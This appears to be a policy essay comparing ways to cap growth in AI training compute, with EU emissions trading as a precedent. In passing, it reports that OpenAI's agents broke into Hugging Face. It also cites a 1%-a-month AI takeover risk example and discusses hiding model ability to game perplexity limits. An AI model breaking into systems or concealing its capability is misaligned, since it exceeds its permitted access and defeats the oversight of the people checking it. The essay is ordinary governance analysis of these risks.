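Auditors could check whether a suspiciously large run produced a usable model. They might look at whether the company released the model, whether its performance kept improving during training, and whether the training data was new or the same material repeated many times. The AI Futures Project wants auditors inside companies to check compliance with its proposed compute rules, and those auditors could do this too.

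Auditors would sometimes struggle to tell a padded run from an honest one that gave a poor return. They would have faced this problem if xAI had trained Grok 4, which was little better than some smaller models, just before a baseline date. Auditors also can't assume that useful work takes a predictable amount of compute. Epoch AI found in 2025 that reasoning training added far more capability per operation than pretraining did. The reasoning training for one version of OpenAI's o1 probably used less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o.

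The AI Futures Project thinks compute rules protect against government favoritism. A usability test would also weaken that protection, because much would depend on the auditor's judgment.

Karpf doubts that auditors inside AI companies can stay independent. He notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that evaluators paid that much will probably depend on the industry's funders, while those paid a fifth of that will eventually apply to work for the company they are checking. He thinks supervisors inside banks are effective only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. This is a case for government auditors, not against auditing, but even they would come under pressure over a baseline worth billions of dollars.

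#### Letting unused room lapse

Finally, the regulator could make baselines expire. If the baseline were the largest run of the past two years, instead of the largest ever, A could not train one huge model and then hold the extra room in reserve. It would have to keep training at that scale or lose the higher limit. This would make inflating the baseline more expensive for a company that doesn't need the room, but wouldn't affect a company that will use it. It would also give every company more reason to train to its limit.

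An early baseline date seems the best of these defenses. It removes most of the opportunity to inflate the baseline, and the regulator doesn't have to judge anyone's motives. An early date also makes the baseline stale, but the regulator can see this and correct for it, at least roughly.

### Penalizing developers that held back

An own-baseline cap also penalizes developers that trained less than they could have. According to Parekh, Anthropic's recent delay moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Suppose that model will use four times as much compute as the company's previous largest, and that a future law sets baselines as of a date between the run's original and delayed finish dates. The new run would not count toward Anthropic's baseline, so the six-week delay would lose the company two years of permitted growth at g = 2.

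OpenAI also stopped parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A company that does this already risks falling behind less cautious rivals, and experts told Fortune (2026) that this is why no company can credibly slow down alone. An own-baseline cap would make that lag permanent, so companies that expect one would have even more reason not to pause.

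An own-baseline cap disadvantages efficient developers in the same way. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays Anthropic's statement that most of its frontier models used no more than 1e26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning, and often considerably less. Another user replied that the statement covers most of the Claude models released this year, but that the strongest could have used more. Still, a company can evidently be among the leaders with training runs no more than a fifth the size of Grok 4's. If Anthropic's largest run were 1e26 FLOP, an own-baseline cap at g = 2 would put it 2.3 years behind xAI in permitted compute, partly because it had used compute efficiently.

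A regulator can protect cautious developers by raising each developer's limit every year, even if the developer doesn't use it. After t years, the limit would be g^t times the original baseline. If B paused for two years, it could do a training run of 1.6e27 FLOP in the third year, whereas the rule based on its latest record would allow only 4e26 FLOP. But B's largest run could then grow eightfold at once, which is the kind of jump a growth cap should prevent. This approach also conflicts with letting unused room expire, because a developer that had inflated its baseline would keep its extra room too. As a compromise, the regulator could preserve room only for pauses that a developer announces in advance and outside evaluators confirm.

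### The case for the rule

Despite these faults, an own-baseline cap has practical advantages. Each developer starts from its current scale, so none has to shrink. Developers do not need to know how large their rivals' runs are, which matters because the industry keeps these figures secret. The regulator can check each company against that company's own records.

Errors in counting compute also do less harm. If a developer consistently overstates its compute by a factor of three, the error appears in both its baseline and its later runs and cancels out, so its true compute can still grow by g. Under a single limit for the whole industry, the same overstatement would restrict the developer to a third of the compute it is permitted.

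The rule should be fairly easy to agree on for similar reasons. A keeps its lead, and B doesn't have to worry that C will overtake it. C has the least reason to sign, but it is also the least able to block a deal. According to Fortune, the AI companies told the government they wanted every company under the same rules at the same time. A common growth factor meets that request in a sense, although the resulting limits differ a hundredfold.

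Safety is another reason to reach the same conclusion. If only A can train at the frontier, the regulator has one company to watch there instead of three. The AI Futures Project, discussing a different kind of rule, gives an example in which each frontier company may run a risk of AI takeover of about 1% a month. If the risks were independent, the total risk over eighteen months would be about 17% with one company, 42% with three and 66% with six. The exact numbers matter less than the increase in risk with each additional company.

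This argument holds only if dangerous capabilities require the largest runs, which Anthropic's figures make doubtful. If a developer can build a frontier model with 1e26 FLOP, then B already has enough compute and C will have it in a little over three years, even without better algorithms. backslashN similarly concludes that, under international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, smaller, unmonitored amounts may soon become dangerous. An own-baseline cap could leave B and C well behind A in compute but not far behind in capability.

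### The charge that slowdowns protect the leaders

When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, several critics replied that his own company would benefit. Karpf argued that Amodei's proposals all favor Anthropic, and that Amodei has consistently wanted regulation that gives the company an advantage, such as making the whole industry adopt testing practices that Anthropic already has. Karpf would rather see the government hold companies liable for the harm they cause, and cites former Federal Trade Commission chair Lina Khan, who thinks the agency could enforce existing rules much more aggressively. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the conservative Washington Examiner, complained that more regulation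 would entrench Anthropic, undermine its competitors and perhaps lead to regulatory capture, in which the dominant company shapes the rules in its favor.

None of them was writing about an own-baseline cap, and Amodei has not proposed one. But the charge applies more to such a cap than to his proposals. Outside testing might favor Anthropic because the company is used to it, but competitors can learn to comply. Under an own-baseline cap, B cannot catch up with A however well it complies.

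Amodei answers that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees only in part, writing that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company and sometimes doesn't. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news of the delay and the 14-day waiting period. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that this latest sacrifice did not involve a large commercial loss.

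People with no lead to protect also want a slowdown. Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, criticizes Amodei for not going far enough and wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious. Such support makes it difficult to dismiss slowdowns in general as a scheme of the leading companies. It does not strengthen the case for capping each developer against its own largest run, since a pause or a limit common to all developers would also slow development.

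Defenders of the rule can also point out that the industry is concentrated even without a cap. CNAS, a Washington think tank, suggested in 2024 that rising training costs alone might produce an oligopoly at the frontier, and Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) describe Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as already dominant. But companies can still change places within that small group. You and Bye note that Anthropic overtook OpenAI, which had been the larger company. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025. An own-baseline cap might not have prevented this, because many of Anthropic's models seem to have used little compute. But it would have closed off the more obvious way to catch up, which is to train a bigger model.

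How much that matters depends on how long the cap lasts. A one-year emergency own-baseline cap would delay B's chance to catch up by about a year, but companies could agree on it quickly, which might well justify the delay. If the government kept renewing the cap, B's best chance of matching A's compute would be for A to stop growing.

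## Capping all developers against a shared frontier or a common schedule

A regulator can instead give every developer the same limit. There are two ways to do this, and people often confuse them because they can produce identical numbers for years. A shared-frontier cap multiplies the largest run that anyone has done:

next year's limit for every developer = g × the largest run by any developer so far

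A common schedule ignores what developers do. The rule-writer picks a starting level L and a growth factor g in advance, and the limit follows from the date:

limit in year t = L × g^t

With g = 2, and with A's record as the largest run, a shared-frontier cap changes little for A and a great deal for the others:

| Developer | Largest run now (FLOP) | Limit next year, own baseline | Limit next year, shared frontier | Permitted jump under the shared frontier |
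|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1e27 | 2e27 | 2e27 | 2-fold |
| B | 2e26 | 4e26 | 2e27 | 10-fold |
| C | 1e25 | 2e25 | 2e27 | 200-fold |

A newcomer that has never trained a model gets the same 2e27 limit. B and C may not be able to use that full allowance. A run of that size costs about $3.7 billion, so a lack of money and chips, rather than the rule, would hold C back for some time.

A common schedule with L = 1e27 also gives 2e27 next year, then 4e27 and 8e27. A shared-frontier cap follows the same path as long as at least one developer trains to the limit each year. If all three developers instead spend two years on better algorithms and smaller models, the shared-frontier limit is still 2e27 in the third year, while the schedule has reached 8e27, and A could then do a run eight times the size of its record. A schedule can therefore let the industry's largest run grow by more than a factor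 of g in one step if developers fall behind it, which a shared-frontier cap never allows.

Both rules treat a cautious developer better than an own-baseline cap does. If Anthropic delays a run by six weeks, its limit for the following year is the same as everyone else's, so the delay sets it back six weeks rather than two years.

### Who gains from a bigger baseline

Under a shared-frontier cap, a follower gains nothing by inflating its largest run unless it overtakes the leader. If B doubles its largest run to 4e26 before the baseline date, A's run is still the industry's largest and the limit is still 2e27. To raise the limit, B would have to train a run more than five times as large as its 2e26 record, and C one more than a hundred times as large as its own.

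The leading developer can raise the shared frontier. If A doubles its record to 2e27, next year's limit becomes 4e27 for everyone. As under an own-baseline cap, doubling the record at g = 2 brings every later limit forward by a year, but here the change applies to all developers. A pays for the oversized run, while B and C get the same increase in their limits for free. The public therefore faces a faster race, even though A gains no relative advantage in permitted compute.

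A might still inflate the limit, because a higher limit helps only companies with enough chips to use it. Suppose B has enough chips for a run of at most 1e27 next year. With a limit of 2e27, A can train a model with twice as much compute as B. If A has inflated the limit to 4e27 and has the chips to use it, A can train with four times as much. Inflation therefore benefits the leader when the cap restrains the leader and a shortage of chips restrains its rivals, which is roughly the situation in an industry with one very large cluster. The benefit ends once the rivals can also reach the limit. A company with no models of its own might want a higher limit too. A chip seller, for example, could sponsor one enormous run to raise the limit, then sell more chips to the whole industry.

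An early baseline date is again the defense, and it works better here. The regulator has only one outdated number to correct, and a mistake in the correction shifts every developer's limit equally without changing their relative positions.

Three drafting details matter a good deal, and the first is when the limit updates. If it rises as soon as someone sets a record, A could train with 2e27 FLOP, B could follow with 4e27 and C with 8e27, all in the same year. The largest data center known to Epoch AI could complete the three runs one after another in about 51 weeks. A cap meant to double each year would then have risen eightfold. To prevent this, the regulator has to base the limit on the record as it stands on one fixed date each year.

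The rule also has to ignore unlawful runs. Otherwise a developer that broke the cap with a run of 1e28 FLOP would raise next year's limit to 2e28 for everybody, including itself. It is harder to decide whether to count runs abroad. If the regulator counts a foreign developer outside its jurisdiction, that developer can loosen the domestic cap whenever it likes. If the regulator leaves it out, domestic companies will complain that the law is making them lose to foreign competitors.

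Finally, every developer's limit depends on one company's count of its own compute. If A overstates its compute threefold, all limits are three times too high. Competitors can also infer from a published limit of 2e27 that A's record is 1e27, which A may regard as a trade secret. The regulator could round the limit, but rounding it by much would change how much compute it permits.

### A schedule fixed in advance

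A common schedule takes the lever away from the leader. Once the law contains the path, no training run can change it. The argument moves to the starting level instead, and a lot depends on that. With g = 2, these are the consequences of four possible levels:

| Starting level L (FLOP) | Limit in year 1 | First year A may exceed its record | First year B may exceed its record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e27 (A's record) | 2e27 | 1 | 1 |
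| 5e26 (Grok 4) | 1e27 | 2 | 1 |
| 2e26 (B's record) | 4e26 | 3 | 1 |
| 1e25 (C's record) | 2e25 | 7 | 5 |

A will lobby for the top row. B has a reason to prefer the third row, which lets it grow immediately and makes A wait until B has nearly caught up. C can exceed its own record in year 1 under all four rows.

Delay also raises the starting level if negotiators set it at the size of the largest existing run and that run keeps growing fivefold a year. With permitted growth of g = 2 per year, a one-year delay makes the limit 2.5 times higher than it would have been under prompt agreement. That gap equals 1.3 years of permitted growth and persists for as long as the schedule lasts.

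The best-known proposal of this kind tried to deal with that problem. Nardo (2023), in *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, argued that humanity should hold the growth of training runs below 0.2 orders of magnitude a year until 2050. Since 10^0.2 is about 1.58, the limit would grow 58% a year, double every 18 months and rise a hundredfold each decade. The formula, for a calendar year Y, is:

log10(limit in FLOP) = 24 + 0.2 × (Y − 2022)

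The 24 stands for 1e24 FLOP, Nardo's estimate of the frontier in 2022. Nardo set the starting date at January 1, 2022, more than a year before publication, so that nobody could get a looser limit by prolonging the negotiations. The permitted growth rate was roughly that of machine learning before AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the boom in deep learning. When Nardo wrote, training compute was growing by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year.

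This schedule would have been strict. Nardo put GPT-4 at 2.8e25 FLOP. Solving the formula for that size gives Y = 2029.24, so OpenAI could not have released the model until March 2029, six years after its actual release in March 2023. The schedule would allow each of the three developers 1e25 FLOP in 2027, which equals C's largest run. B could not repeat its largest run until mid-2033, and A could not repeat its own until 2037.

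Nardo proposed measuring an "effective training footprint" rather than raw FLOP alone. This footprint includes the compute used to train any model the developer started from, adds up the compute of the components in a combined system, and rises by a factor of r if a new method cuts the compute needed for a given result by a factor of r. The last adjustment accounts for algorithmic progress, which a plain FLOP cap misses, but somebody would have to estimate r.

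Among other weaknesses, readers of the proposal pointed out that a ceiling set in the past would be very hard to get others to accept, because every country or company without its own GPT-4 would be agreeing to second-class status until 2029. One reader argued that nuclear non-proliferation worked because the states that already had the weapons could threaten the rest, a power that GPT-4 did not give OpenAI. Nardo replied that the proposal was a target for people to rally around, like the 2°C climate target, and not a policy. That answers the objection if the ceiling is only a slogan, but a rule that needs signatories would still have to start at or near the present frontier.

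Another objection concerned overhang, which is existing computing capacity that the rule forbids anyone to combine in one training run. If chips accumulate faster than the limit rises, a defector can jump further ahead every year. Nardo pointed out that 58% is faster than the improvement of individual chips, but companies also buy more chips each year. If the industry's total capacity grew 2.5-fold annually, then over five years it would grow by about ten times as much as a limit rising 58% a year, and about three times as much as one that doubled annually. Some readers therefore wanted a rate slightly above hardware growth, or a path that closes the gap slowly. One replied that the compute needed for transformative AI might not be far off, in which case policing an overhang could be easier than making such systems safe in a hurry. I can't settle this from the arithmetic, because it depends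 on how well the regulator can catch defectors.

A third, more basic complaint was that the limit should not grow on a fixed timetable at all. The reader who raised it noted that climate targets do not grant a set amount of warming per decade, and preferred a moratorium until people could measure progress in understanding the systems. The objection applies to any schedule, because a schedule loosens the cap on the appointed date whether or not safety research has kept up. A legislature can revise the schedule, but if developers expect it to do so every few years to match the largest run, the rule becomes a shared-frontier cap with a delay, and the leading developer can again influence the limit through the size of its own runs.

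### More developers at the frontier

The main drawback of a common limit is that it lets more developers reach the frontier, and each one adds its own chance of an accident. An own-baseline cap keeps B 2.3 years behind A at g = 2, whereas a common limit lets B catch up within a year if it can pay for the compute, and C later. This helps competition, but it means monitoring several companies instead of just one.

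Before the pacing debate, Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected that the total compute available for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assigned 30% to 40% of it to training models for release, spread that share over models of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017 to 2023, and ran the simulation a thousand times. They compared fixed thresholds with "frontier-connected" ones, which cover every model within a set distance of the largest training run to date.

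| Threshold | Median forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1e25 FLOP, total by end of 2028 | 165 models | 103–306 |
| Above 1e26 FLOP, total by end of 2028 | 81 models | 45–148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new models per year, 2025–2028 | 14–16 models | 6–35 |

The first two rows are running totals and the last is an annual count, so the contrast is smaller than it looks. Subtracting the 2027 median from the 2028 median gives about 48 new models above 1e25 in 2028 and 34 above 1e26, compared with 15 near the frontier. Still, the count near the frontier stays flat while the others climb. Kumar and Manning suggest that regulators may like this constancy, but add that the right kind of threshold depends on whether danger comes from a model's absolute size or from its position relative to the frontier. The forecast is also imprecise. When they tested the method on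 past years, the actual counts near the frontier, 19 in 2021 and 16 in 2022, were about twice the median forecasts, though within the 90% intervals.

Another parameter in their model is more useful for a growth cap. It is the largest run's share of all the compute used to train the models released in a year. A share of 50% means at most two developers can train at that scale, while 5% leaves room in theory for twenty. Excluding an outlier in 2018, the share ranged from 46% in 2020 to 10% in 2024. Kumar and Manning expected more developers at the top and cited xAI, Inflection and Mistral as newcomers. xAI has since trained the largest known model, but Epoch estimates that Mistral's largest run used only about one twenty-fourth as much compute.

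None of this assumed a cap. A cap limits the largest run while total training compute keeps growing, so the largest run's share of the total falls and more runs of that size become possible. If that share starts at 20%, there is enough compute for five runs of maximum size. If the total then grows 4.1-fold a year while the limit doubles each year, there is enough for 43 such runs after three years. If the total grows 2.5-fold a year, there is enough for about ten. A tighter common cap makes the frontier more crowded, and the steady count of 14 to 16 models would no longer hold.

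A common cap could make developers more reckless by narrowing the gaps between them. A company with a two-year lead can spend six months on testing, while one with three equal rivals may feel that it cannot. But the cap also removes part of the reason to race. If nobody may train beyond 2e27 FLOP this year, a developer that pauses cannot fall behind in permitted scale, and it knows in advance how large its rivals' models can be. Developers would still compete over algorithms, data, reinforcement learning and release dates. I suspect crowding would intensify competition in those areas and reduce it in scale, with the balance depending on how much scale still matters. Combining a cap on individual runs with a limit on research compute would leave developers less to race over.

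### Tying the limit to open-weight models

The reference could be the largest open-weight model, one whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, rather than the largest run of any kind. American export policy came close to this in the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a license to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad and exempted open-weight models. According to the National Law Review, officials would presume approval for a list of allied countries and denial everywhere else, and the count of training operations included those performed after pretraining.

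The control applied above 1e26 operations. *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door*, a newsletter essay, reports that the Bureau thought fewer than five models in the world exceeded that figure. Kumar and Manning's median estimate is 81 models by the end of 2028, so a fixed threshold would soon have covered far more models than originally intended. An automatically generated summary in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, describes the threshold as adjustable. It makes sense to adjust it to match open-weight models, because guarding a closed model achieves little once anyone can download an equally strong one.

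The rule was never properly tested, because exporters did not have to comply with most of it until May 15, 2025, and the Trump administration rescinded it that month, as *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door* recounts.

One advantage of using open-weight models as the baseline for a growth cap is that outsiders can inspect the weights and count the parameters, although estimating training compute also requires knowing how much data the developer used. The drawback is that open-weight models lag behind closed ones, by six to seven months in cyber capabilities according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. If the lag in training compute were the same, and compute grew fivefold a year, the largest closed run would use about 2.4 times as much compute as the largest open one. With g = 2, A's first limit would then be about 16% below its record. This conversion is rough because a lag in capability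 can differ from a lag in compute.

To inflate the limit, A would have to publish the weights of a larger model. A would be reluctant to give away a good model, but would lose nothing extra by giving away a padded, wasteful one. A foreign developer that publishes its models could also raise the limit. A government that worries about dangerous models might not want a rule that rewards companies for releasing very large ones.

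### Common limits on perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a shared limit on a different quantity. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for comparing developers by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Its log-perplexity is the average surprise:

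log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of log p over N tokens

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower scores are better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69 using natural logarithms.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects more transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

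Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, with others to follow, and on what they must achieve before anyone crosses it. One possible milestone is a successor to the current method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. Like the other two limits, this one applies to the whole industry, but it moves when safety research reaches a goal rather than when a competitor sets a record or a year passes. It comes close to what the reader who wanted a moratorium had asked Nardo for. It also accounts for improvements in pretraining algorithms, which a cap in FLOP misses.

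Recent data strengthen the case against a common schedule. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the earlier rate but less than five months at the later one. Anyone who had based a schedule on the old trend in 2025 would have greatly overestimated how much time it provided.

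Mowshowitz quotes two favorable responses to the post. Sam Altman called it OpenAI's most important publication in a while, and Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation group METR called perplexity a natural metric for limits. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's own loss curve but named three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

#### Tokenizers

The most immediate objection is that the score is an average per token, and companies split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models get lower scores and would look closer to any common limit. If a different tokenizer split the same text into 30% more tokens and GPT-3.5's total surprise stayed the same, its score would drop from 0.99 to 0.76, the level at which OpenAI's models began making mathematical discoveries.

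In principle, a simple remedy is to divide the total surprise by the number of characters instead of tokens. OpenAI employees quickly replied that an adjustment was not hard and that they had made no specific proposal. Davidmanheim was not satisfied, and thought that people seeking a common rule in good faith should not leave others to explain why it needs adjusting to be fair. The choice of test text also matters. OpenAI measured its models on its own code, which favors OpenAI, but Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble a common dataset.

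#### Gaming the score

A compute baseline gives developers a reason to inflate their compute before the baseline date, whereas a limit on perplexity gives them a reason to make their models look weak. Larsen and colleagues give a deliberately silly example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity as soon as a Z appears in the text but could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that, but if a company trains a model to predict several tokens at once or changes the tokenizer in some odd way, it may be unclear whether it is cheating. Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and data, then train the model a little further to bring out any ability the company had hidden.

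Davidmanheim expects perplexity to be harder to game than most alternatives, except by deliberate sabotage on a given dataset. Even a score that no one has gamed can mislead. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that if a compact model of the usual transformer design predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence on which it has very low perplexity and still gets the answer wrong. The paper also finds that the model with lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. These results concern particular sequences and do not show that average perplexity over a large body of text is useless for tracking progress.

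I think the omission of post-training is more serious. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart, because OpenAI's progress in that period came mostly from reinforcement learning and reasoning. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's level would have stopped little of that progress. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough for post-training to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build stronger systems despite the limit. They would still adopt the proposal as a first standard that others could amend, provided a reasonable third party acts as judge, though Pachocki did not name one.

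### When rivals agree on limits among themselves

Competitors that set a common limit by private agreement risk violating competition law. Section 1 of the U.S. Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union expressly covers agreements that limit production, technical development or investment. A promise by A, B and C not to train beyond 2e27 FLOP arguably limits production, technical development and investment. In the United States, customers who wanted better or cheaper models could sue for triple damages.

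Good intentions are a weak defense against an antitrust charge. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe work. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW 875 million euros because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI companies would say their case was different because they were holding back a technology that threatened the public rather than one that protected it. European law can also exempt an agreement that improves products or promotes technical progress and gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, but a company would have to be quite confident of that argument to rely on it.

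The antitrust risk depends on the baseline. An own-baseline agreement would preserve each rival's relative position, which resembles dividing up a market. A shared-frontier agreement treats rivals alike, but someone must collect the size of their largest runs every year. If competitors exchange these figures directly, that is a separate problem, but an independent body could collect them and announce only the limit. Under a common schedule, the parties don't need to exchange anything further once they have agreed on L and g, although the agreement itself is still a restraint.

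Companies could each adopt the common limits without an agreement, and Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea as one that labs could use this way. But a company that fears losing its lead will want assurance that the others will do the same, and exchanging assurances starts to look like an agreement. Even without legal obstacles, getting every company on board is difficult, as The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* noted when it reported that Altman had taken employees through three proposals the industry had discussed.

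Altman connects perplexity limits to a White House accord in which, by his account, the labs agreed to develop safety standards. Such an accord cannot by itself suspend the antitrust statutes. Congress could pass an exemption or put the limit into law, so that companies would be obeying a statute instead of a bargain with their competitors. American law generally allows rivals to lobby together for such a statute and for the starting level that suits them.

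## How EU emissions trading moved from past emissions to benchmarks

The European Union had to choose between firm-specific and common baselines in its carbon dioxide policy. Its emissions trading system (EU ETS) began in 2005 and covers power stations and heavy industry. Each year, a plant's operator must hand over one allowance for every tonne of CO2 the plant emitted. The EU limits the total number of allowances, and companies can trade them.

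The EU ETS resembles a pool cap on compute more than a run cap. A company with too few free allowances can still expand by buying more, so its baseline determines how much it pays but doesn't limit how much it may emit. A low baseline therefore harms a company less than it would under an own-baseline cap without trading. Even so, some companies changed their output to get more free allowances.

The rule for giving free allowances to industry has changed twice:

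| Phase | Years | What a plant's free allowances depend on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2005–2012 | Mostly its own past emissions, under national plans |
| 3 | 2013–2020 | A common benchmark multiplied by its past output |
| 4 | 2021–2030 | The same, with an adjustment when recent output moves by more than 15% |

### Free allowances for past emissions

At first, national governments decided how many allowances each plant received. The 2003 directive that created the system required them to give away at least 95% of allowances in phase 1 (2005–2007) and at least 90% in phase 2 (2008–2012). Most national plans based these allocations largely on past emissions, a method called grandfathering. *EU ETS, Free Allocations and Activity Level Thresholds* (Branger, Ponssard and colleagues, 2015) traces grandfathering to the American acid rain program, which gave the owners of existing plants free permits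 to compensate them for a change in the rules.

Grandfathering soon led to over-allocation: plants received more free allowances than they needed to cover their emissions. In phase 1, governments had little reliable data on individual plants and relied heavily on figures and forecasts from the companies. When operators first reported verified emissions in 2006, the total was below the number of allowances. Companies could not carry phase 1 allowances over into phase 2, and the price fell almost to zero in 2007.

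In phase 2 the cause was the financial crisis. A plant's free allowances stayed the same when its output fell, so it could sell the ones it no longer needed. Cement makers did especially well out of this, because demand for cement fell by half or more in several countries between 2007 and 2012. Branger and Quirion (2014) estimate that the European cement industry made €3.5 billion from over-allocation, mostly because production slowed. They credit the trading system with only a small technological improvement, a 2% reduction in emissions between 2005 and 2011, give or take 1.1 percentage points. (Over-allocation profits are different from windfall profits, which companies make by charging customers for allowances they got free.)

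Grandfathering can also give companies a reason to keep their emissions up. Suppose a government bases a plant's free allowances for the next five years on its average emissions over the previous four. One extra tonne of CO2 in one of those four years raises the average by a quarter of a tonne, which earns the plant 1.25 free allowances over the following five years. The extra tonne costs one allowance when the plant emits it. The plant would therefore earn more from the extra tonne than it spent, unless the price of allowances fell or the government changed the formula. Emitting more to get more free allowances is called baseline inflation. A company that cut its emissions early would lose free allowances under the same formula.

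The incentive disappears if companies know that the government will never update the baseline. But governments did not want a permanent baseline, because it would keep giving owners allowances for plants they closed long ago. Rules in Phases 1 and 2 already took allowances away from plants that closed, which gave owners a reason to keep bad plants running. Branger and colleagues cite a study of the American cement industry which found that a closure rule would prolong the life of old, inefficient plants. A compute rule under which unused baselines lapse would have a similar effect.

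### The phase 3 formula

For phase 3 the EU replaced the national plans with one formula for all member states. The European Commission's *Commission Decision 2011/278/EU* (2011) contains the details, which come down to four numbers:

free allowances per year = benchmark × historical activity level × leakage factor × correction factor

The benchmark is a standard number of allowances per tonne of product. For each product, the Commission started from the average emissions per tonne of the most efficient 10% of plants in 2007 and 2008. It did not adjust for a plant's location, fuel, raw materials or technology. Industry associations collected most of the data from their members, and the Commission and its consultants checked it. Where they could not get good data, as with liquid iron from blast furnaces, the Commission used technical literature.

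The historical activity level is the plant's median annual production in 2005–2008, or in 2009–2010 if that is higher. All six years were over when the Commission adopted the decision in April 2011, so no company could raise its output in those years in response to the final text. The median of four years also gives little weight to one unusual year. If a plant produced 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 2.0 million tonnes, its mean output was 1.2 million tonnes and its median 1.0 million. The median suits an industry whose output is fairly steady but, like an average, would work badly for fast-growing training runs.

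The leakage factor concerns carbon leakage, in which production moves to countries where companies don't pay for emissions. It was 1 for industries the EU considered at significant risk, including cement and steel. For the others it fell from 0.8 in 2013 to 0.3 in 2020. Power companies generally received no free allowances for the electricity they produced and had to buy them, mostly at auction.

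The correction factor kept the total number of free allowances within the limit. The Commission added up what every plant would receive based on its benchmark and historical activity level, before applying the leakage factor. If the total exceeded the limit, the Commission reduced all the allocations by the same percentage. The original factor for 2013 was 0.9427.

#### One product, two plants

Grey cement clinker shows how the formula changed the incentives. Clinker is the material that cement makers grind to make ordinary cement, and making it causes most of the industry's emissions. Its phase 3 benchmark was 0.766 allowances per tonne. Suppose two plants each produced a million tonnes a year in the reference period and still do. The clean one emits 0.75 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of clinker, and the dirty one emits 0.95. In 2013 each would have received:

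0.766 × 1,000,000 × 1 × 0.9427 ≈ 722,000 free allowances

The table compares this with a grandfathering rule that gives each plant 95% of its past emissions:

| | Clean plant | Dirty plant |
|---|---|---|
| Annual emissions (tonnes of CO2) | 750,000 | 950,000 |
| Free allowances under grandfathering | 712,500 | 902,500 |
| Allowances it must buy | 37,500 | 47,500 |
| Free allowances under the benchmark | 722,000 | 722,000 |
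| Allowances it must buy | 28,000 | 228,000 |

Under grandfathering, the dirty plant gets 190,000 more free allowances a year than the clean one for making the same amount of clinker. Under the benchmark, both plants get the same number of free allowances, and the dirty plant has to buy eight times as many as the clean one. At €8 per allowance, roughly the price companies expected for 2013, the dirty plant would pay about €1.8 million and the clean plant about €220,000.

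The phase 3 formula used past output, so it was not yet output-based allocation. If either plant had produced an extra 100,000 tonnes in 2014, its free allowances would not have changed, apart from the yearly change in the correction factor. The clean plant would have needed another 75,000 allowances and the dirty plant another 95,000. Both therefore paid the full carbon price on the emissions from any extra production. Free allocation did respond to large additions to a plant's capacity, which could draw on a reserve for new entrants, and to large falls in output.

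#### Where past emissions still counted

The Commission could not define a benchmark for everything. It set 52 product benchmarks, plus one for heat and one for fuel. Plants making other products received allowances based on the heat or fuel they had used. For emissions from chemical reactions that no benchmark covered, plants received allowances equal to 97% of their past emissions, so grandfathering continued for these emissions.

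The definition of a product also mattered, because a benchmark treats clean and dirty producers alike only if they fall under the same definition. The phase 3 benchmark was 1.328 allowances per tonne for liquid iron from a blast furnace, but only 0.283 for ordinary steel from an electric arc furnace, which mostly melts scrap. The two are different products at different stages of steelmaking, but a steelmaker that replaced its blast furnace with an electric arc furnace would move to the lower benchmark, and so could lose free allowances by choosing the cleaner method.

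A regulator collecting old compute records could copy several of the EU's data rules. An independent verifier had to check each plant's figures, and a plant with unverified data normally got no free allowances. An operator with missing records had to fill the gap with a cautious estimate of at most 90% of the value indicated by the available data, so operators could not gain by losing the records of a bad year.

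### How cement makers gamed the activity thresholds

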